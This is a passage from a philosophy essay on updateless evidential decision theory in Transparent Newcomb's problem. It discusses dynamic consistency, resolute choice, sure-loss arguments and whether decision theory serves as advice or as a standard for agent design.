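If the predictor has a 1% error rate, an agent that has not yet looked prefers OT (one-box if the box is full, two-box if it is empty), which has an expected value of $990,010, to TT (two-box either way), which has an expected value of $11,000. Once the agent has updated on seeing a full box, it prefers two-boxing by $1,000. A critic can object that the agent adopts a plan that its later preferences reject.

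Huttegger and Rothfus make the objection precise with a decision tree, which shows where an agent acts and where it learns something. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if, whenever it finds a plan acceptable at one point in the tree, it also finds the rest of the plan acceptable at any later point the plan can lead to.

An agent that plans with updateless EDT but then acts on updated preferences fails the test at the full box, which OT can lead to. The empty box does not cause this failure. If the predictor is perfect and its rule is part of the tree, OT cannot lead to an empty box, so the test does not apply there. Huttegger and Rothfus doubt that consistency should extend to points an agent's own plan rules out, because an agent that reached one might learn something about itself that overturns its earlier ranking.

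Many decision theorists consider dynamic consistency a requirement of rationality. Peter Hammond used it in 1988 to justify maximising expected utility. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, Rothfus's 2020 paper proves that Jeffrey's version of EDT is dynamically consistent for a restricted class of problems, then gives an example where it fails outside that class.

Huttegger and Rothfus find that the result depends on what "if B is full, I one-box" means. If it is a material conditional, an agent that maximises desirability can be dynamically inconsistent. They prove that the agent is consistent if its planning conditionals have two properties, which they take from the philosopher Richard Bradley:

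- The agent prefers "if X, then Y" to "if X, then Z" exactly when it prefers "X and Y" to "X and Z".
- The value of a plan that covers every case is the sum of the values of its separate conditionals.

In the transparent problem, these properties have the same costly result as the time-consistency requirement of Everitt and colleagues. "B is full and I two-box" is worth more than "B is full and I one-box", so the agent must also prefer the plan of two-boxing if B is full to the plan of one-boxing if B is full, and it ends up with TT.

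Updateless EDT ranks responses to a full box in the opposite order, because it counts the policy as evidence about whether B will be full. Huttegger and Rothfus also prove that an agent whose ranking of conditionals conflicts with its ranking of the matching conjunctions will reverse a preference between plans in some decision tree. But their proof assumes that the agent updates its preferences by conditioning on what it learns, so it does not apply to an agent that never chooses by updated preferences.

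*The entangled dimensions of decision theory* distinguishes four ways an agent can relate its earlier and later choices. The table applies them to an evidential agent under the standard rule with a 1% error rate.

| Agent | Before looking | On seeing B full | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | plans OT and does not foresee changing its mind | two-boxes | $11,000 |
| Sophisticated | foresees that it will two-box | two-boxes | $11,000 |
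| Resolute | plans OT | updates its beliefs but keeps to the plan | $990,010 |
| Updateless | ranks policies by the prior | uses the same ranking | $990,010 |

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice, in which an agent keeps to a plan it made earlier. An agent that first hears of the problem when the box is already open has no such plan. Cohesive decision theory does not require an earlier plan or commitment, as Meacham stresses, and neither does updateless EDT.

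The updateless agent passes the consistency test because, in front of the full box, it still uses the ranking that made OT acceptable at the start. In the dissertation *The Logic of Planning*, Rothfus defends the principle that a rational agent's own attitudes never prevent it from carrying out the plan that was best beforehand. The updateless agent also satisfies this principle, while updating EDT violates it here.

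A critic may think this is too easy. Huttegger and Rothfus consider someone who loses her preference for a plan halfway through, then regains it and completes the plan. They argue that she was still open to criticism at the middle stage, and that her initial attitudes deserve no special treatment. If we remove the start of the decision tree, the middle becomes the start of a new problem. If we do this to Transparent Newcomb, the problem begins with the agent seeing the million, and two-boxing pays more.

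McClennen responds by rejecting *separability*, the principle that the best way to continue depends only on what lies ahead. An updateless evidentialist can add that cutting off the earlier part of the problem removes the predictor's examination of the agent's policy.

The remaining complaint is that the agent's act does not fit the beliefs it holds at that moment, rather than that the agent changes its mind. In front of a full box, the updateless agent believes that B holds a million dollars, wants as much money as possible, and takes $1,000 less than it could. I find this the most serious candidate for a clash, and it arises from an observation that the agent fully expected.

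 The defence is that rationality applies to the policy, and that an act is rational if the best policy contains it.

*Deference and Decision*, another paper whose abstract PhilPeople lists, shows that the critic's position has difficulties too. It considers the principle that an agent should not use the value of events inconsistent with its evidence, and the principle that an agent who knows what a better-informed version of itself would do should already do the same. No theory that agrees with EDT and causal decision theory wherever those two agree can satisfy both principles. Updateless EDT clearly violates the first, because its argument for one-boxing when the agent sees that B is full depends on games in which B is empty.

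Updating EDT also has an internal conflict. Meacham asks whether a decision theory would recommend following itself. Before the boxes appear, always taking one box is worth $990,000 and following updating EDT is worth $11,000, so updating EDT favours always taking one box. This holds even for an agent that expects to update correctly, keep the same values and almost certainly never deviate from updating EDT.

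Choosing a policy once lets the updateless agent escape the charge of incoherence, but it also means that Hammond's argument for expected utility doesn't apply. That argument compares what an agent chooses at different points in many decision trees, and the updateless agent has no later choices that must be consistent with the first. It therefore needs some other reason to maximise expected utility, such as axioms about how to rank lotteries.

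### Sure losses

Dynamic inconsistency can expose an agent to a *sure loss*, which is a set of trades that the agent accepts even though they are certain to leave it worse off than declining them all.

Suppose a broker offers, before the agent looks, to bind it to one-boxing if B is full. The broker charges $1 for this, and $500 to release the agent after it has looked. A naive agent pays the $1 because it prefers OT. If it then sees the million, it pays the $500 because being released lets it collect another $1,000. The agent takes both boxes whether B is full or empty, as it would have done without the broker, but it has spent $501 if B is full and $1 if B is empty.

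An updateless agent evaluates the whole sequence at once. A predictor with a 1% error rate foresees the release and leaves B empty 99 times in 100, so the sequence is worth $10,994. Having OT and ignoring the broker is worth $990,010, so the agent ignores the broker.

The general argument is short. If every result that could follow from accepting a package is worse than every result that could follow from declining it, then the average result of accepting is also worse:

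E[U | accept] < E[U | decline].

Declining is a policy too, so an agent that chooses the policy with the highest conditional expectation will not choose a policy of accepting. This assumes that the policy covers every offer, that the agent can decline them all, and that both expectations are defined and finite. The agent must also keep the same prior and utilities throughout and follow its policy.

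One can define a sure loss more broadly, as a package that leaves the agent worse off in each state of the world than declining would in that state. The argument then needs the assumption that accepting is not evidence about the state. Without that assumption, one-boxing on a closed box counts as a sure loss of $1,000, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever B contains. Updateless EDT accepts this loss, as ordinary EDT does, and calling it exploitation restates the case for causal decision theory.

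Updating theories do worse in a case that Meacham takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, fast enough to finish within two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 unit to her, the next 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Each piece improves her total whatever she does about the others, so both EDT and causal decision theory tell her to take it. She takes them all and ends with −9, although she would have ended with 0 if she had declined them all.

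A policy selector rejects "take every piece" because it is worth −9, while taking only the first ten is worth about 0.999. No policy is best, since Eve could always do better by taking one more piece. The theory therefore needs a rule, like the one Meacham adopts, that lets her stop close enough to the upper limit of 1.

Updating EDT can also choose bets on which it should expect to lose money. In Arntzenius's example, the Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. The agent always backs the Red Sox, because if it hears "win" it prefers winning $2 to winning $1, and if it hears "lose" it prefers losing $1 to losing $2. Its expected loss over the ten games is $7. Updateless EDT ranks the policies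 before any announcement and always backs the Yankees, for an expected gain of $7.

The sure-loss argument does not cover trades offered only after an excluded observation. With a perfect predictor and the standard rule, an agent with OT could have a policy that includes giving its $1,000 to a stranger whenever B is empty. This does not lower the value of its policy, because B is always full. Nobody could profit from it unless they were able to empty the box.

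### The rest of the agent's life

An excluded observation has probability zero given the policy, and so does every longer history that begins with it. The agent's response to the empty box is therefore only the first of many policy entries that get zero weight in the expected utility calculation. If the agent then faced one two-way choice a day for 40 years, about 2^14,610 ways of making those choices would tie. Updateless EDT permits all of them, including giving away everything the agent owns, as long as no prediction depends on these entries.

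Huttegger and Rothfus define a plan so that it covers only the points an agent could reach by following it. With a perfect predictor under the standard rule, this definition would make OO and OT the same plan and remove the tie. But the agent would still have no instructions if it found B empty. The simplification is not possible under the strict rule, because the predictor has to know how the agent would respond to an empty box before it can determine whether the agent will see one.

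Small errors and ranked beliefs both give the agent a reason to prefer OT, but each adds an assumption about which mistakes are likely. Basic conditional probabilities supply beliefs for use after the observation. To get advice from them, the theory also needs a rule for when to use them, for example:

1. Find all the policies with the highest value by the prior.
2. Among these, pick one whose entries for excluded observations are best by the beliefs the agent would have there.

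The order of the steps is essential. Under the standard rule, the first step leaves OO and OT, and the second picks OT. Under the strict rule, the first step leaves only OO. An agent that began instead by choosing the best response to an empty box would end up with OT under the strict rule too, and would lose the million.

The second step requires the agent to imagine the excluded observation, which they can do in two ways. Huttegger and Rothfus illustrate these with someone who is sure that a prestigious law firm will not offer them a job. If the firm *were* to make an offer, they should accept. But if an offer *in fact* arrives, the most likely explanation is that the job is less prestigious than they thought, so they should decline. Huttegger and Rothfus argue that planning uses the second kind of supposition. An agent planning for an empty box would therefore ask what seeing one would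 imply about the predictor, the rule or themselves.

Another repair is to use the evidence-free prior that Meacham prefers. An agent with no evidence could hardly be certain that a particular predictor never errs, so its prior would give some weight to an empty box under OT and to everything that might follow.

That weight may be tiny, and the same prior must also allow for the strict rule, which favours OO even if the rule is very unlikely. The repair therefore depends on what one should believe before having any evidence, and philosophers disagree about that.

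Without a repair, updateless EDT is incomplete rather than incoherent, because it requires no particular act after an excluded observation, whereas an incoherent theory would require incompatible acts. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Huttegger and Rothfus cite, takes a similar view of games. He holds that rationality places no substantive constraint on moves at positions that the model rules out, and that everything depends on how the player would revise its attitudes there.

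### Advice or design

How much the gap matters depends on what a decision theory is for. It might be for advising someone already in a situation, in which case it recommends an act based on that person's present beliefs, desires and options. Or it might be a standard for designing an agent beforehand. A decision problem then takes a whole decision procedure as input and determines what happens to an agent that uses it. The problem may use the procedure more than once, as when a predictor works out what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

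Standard decision theory is closer to advice. It requires agents to privilege the perspective of the time of decision (Greene 2013, *Rationality and Success*). DiGiovanni defends that perspective in *Against dynamic consistency*. The earlier self decides the earlier act and the later self decides the later one, so neither could entirely control a loss that results from both. If the earlier self can psychologically bind the later one to one-boxing, it should, but then updateless decision theory is unnecessary. If it can't, the later self should do what is best from its own perspective.

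On this reading, an updateless theory has trouble explaining why someone in front of a full box should leave the $1,000. Isaacs and Levinstein say that cohesive decision theory recommends one-boxing because one-boxing conforms to a hypothetical prior plan. The person may never have made such a plan, and may reasonably ask why it should bind them. Bermúdez (2010) finds a similar tension in resolute choice, which seems compelling from one perspective but has to guide action from another.

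The design reading favours updateless EDT. As Demski argued, a theory can deserve credit if agents built to follow it never face the bad situation, just as agents with OO never see an empty box under a perfect strict predictor.

One can turn this into a requirement that the beliefs a problem gives an agent match what happens to agents that use the same decision procedure. Telling an agent with OO that it faces an empty box violates this condition if the predictor is perfect and strict. A more demanding version also applies to the agent as the predictor imagines it. That agent may know only that B *appears* full, and must allow that it may be part of a forecast. It can then one-box even after updating, much as an agent does when it suspects that it is the predictor's model. The design reading therefore supports updateless choice only if one accepts the first, weaker condition.

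Lewis resisted restrictions of this kind. He thought decision theory should also advise people who are not fully rational, at least if what they lack is self-knowledge. Someone who was sure they had OO and now faces an empty box may be such a person.

The design reading also has a drawback. An updating theory needs only the agent's current beliefs, but an updateless theory also needs a prior, and the description of a problem does not specify which prior to build in. An updateless procedure with one prior may do badly in a problem that suits a different prior.

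Perhaps advice and design answer different questions. One can object that an agent is a collection of choices with a common purpose, and that good advice should not set its earlier and later selves against each other. But this does not settle the transparent problem, because replacing TT with OT helps the self that has not looked and costs the self that sees a full box $1,000, by that self's own beliefs. If a rule against conflict allows only changes that harm none of the selves, it does not support the switch. Such a rule can favour OT only if it gives priority to the prior.

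The two readings lead to different verdicts on the four charges.

| Charge | As advice in front of the box | As a standard for design |
|---|---|---|
| No beliefs after an excluded observation | stands, but applies equally to updating theories | harmless if the problem is as described |
| Plan and later preference disagree | becomes the complaint that the act does not fit current beliefs | fails, because one ranking governs every act |
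| Sure loss | fails under the assumptions above | fails under the same assumptions |
| No guidance afterwards | stands unless the theory adds a repair | matters only if the description might be wrong |

Real designers always have some doubt about the description, which gives the neglected entries some weight. A designer with no doubt could still tell the agent to take the $1,000 if it found B empty, since under the standard rule this instruction doesn't lower the expected payoff.
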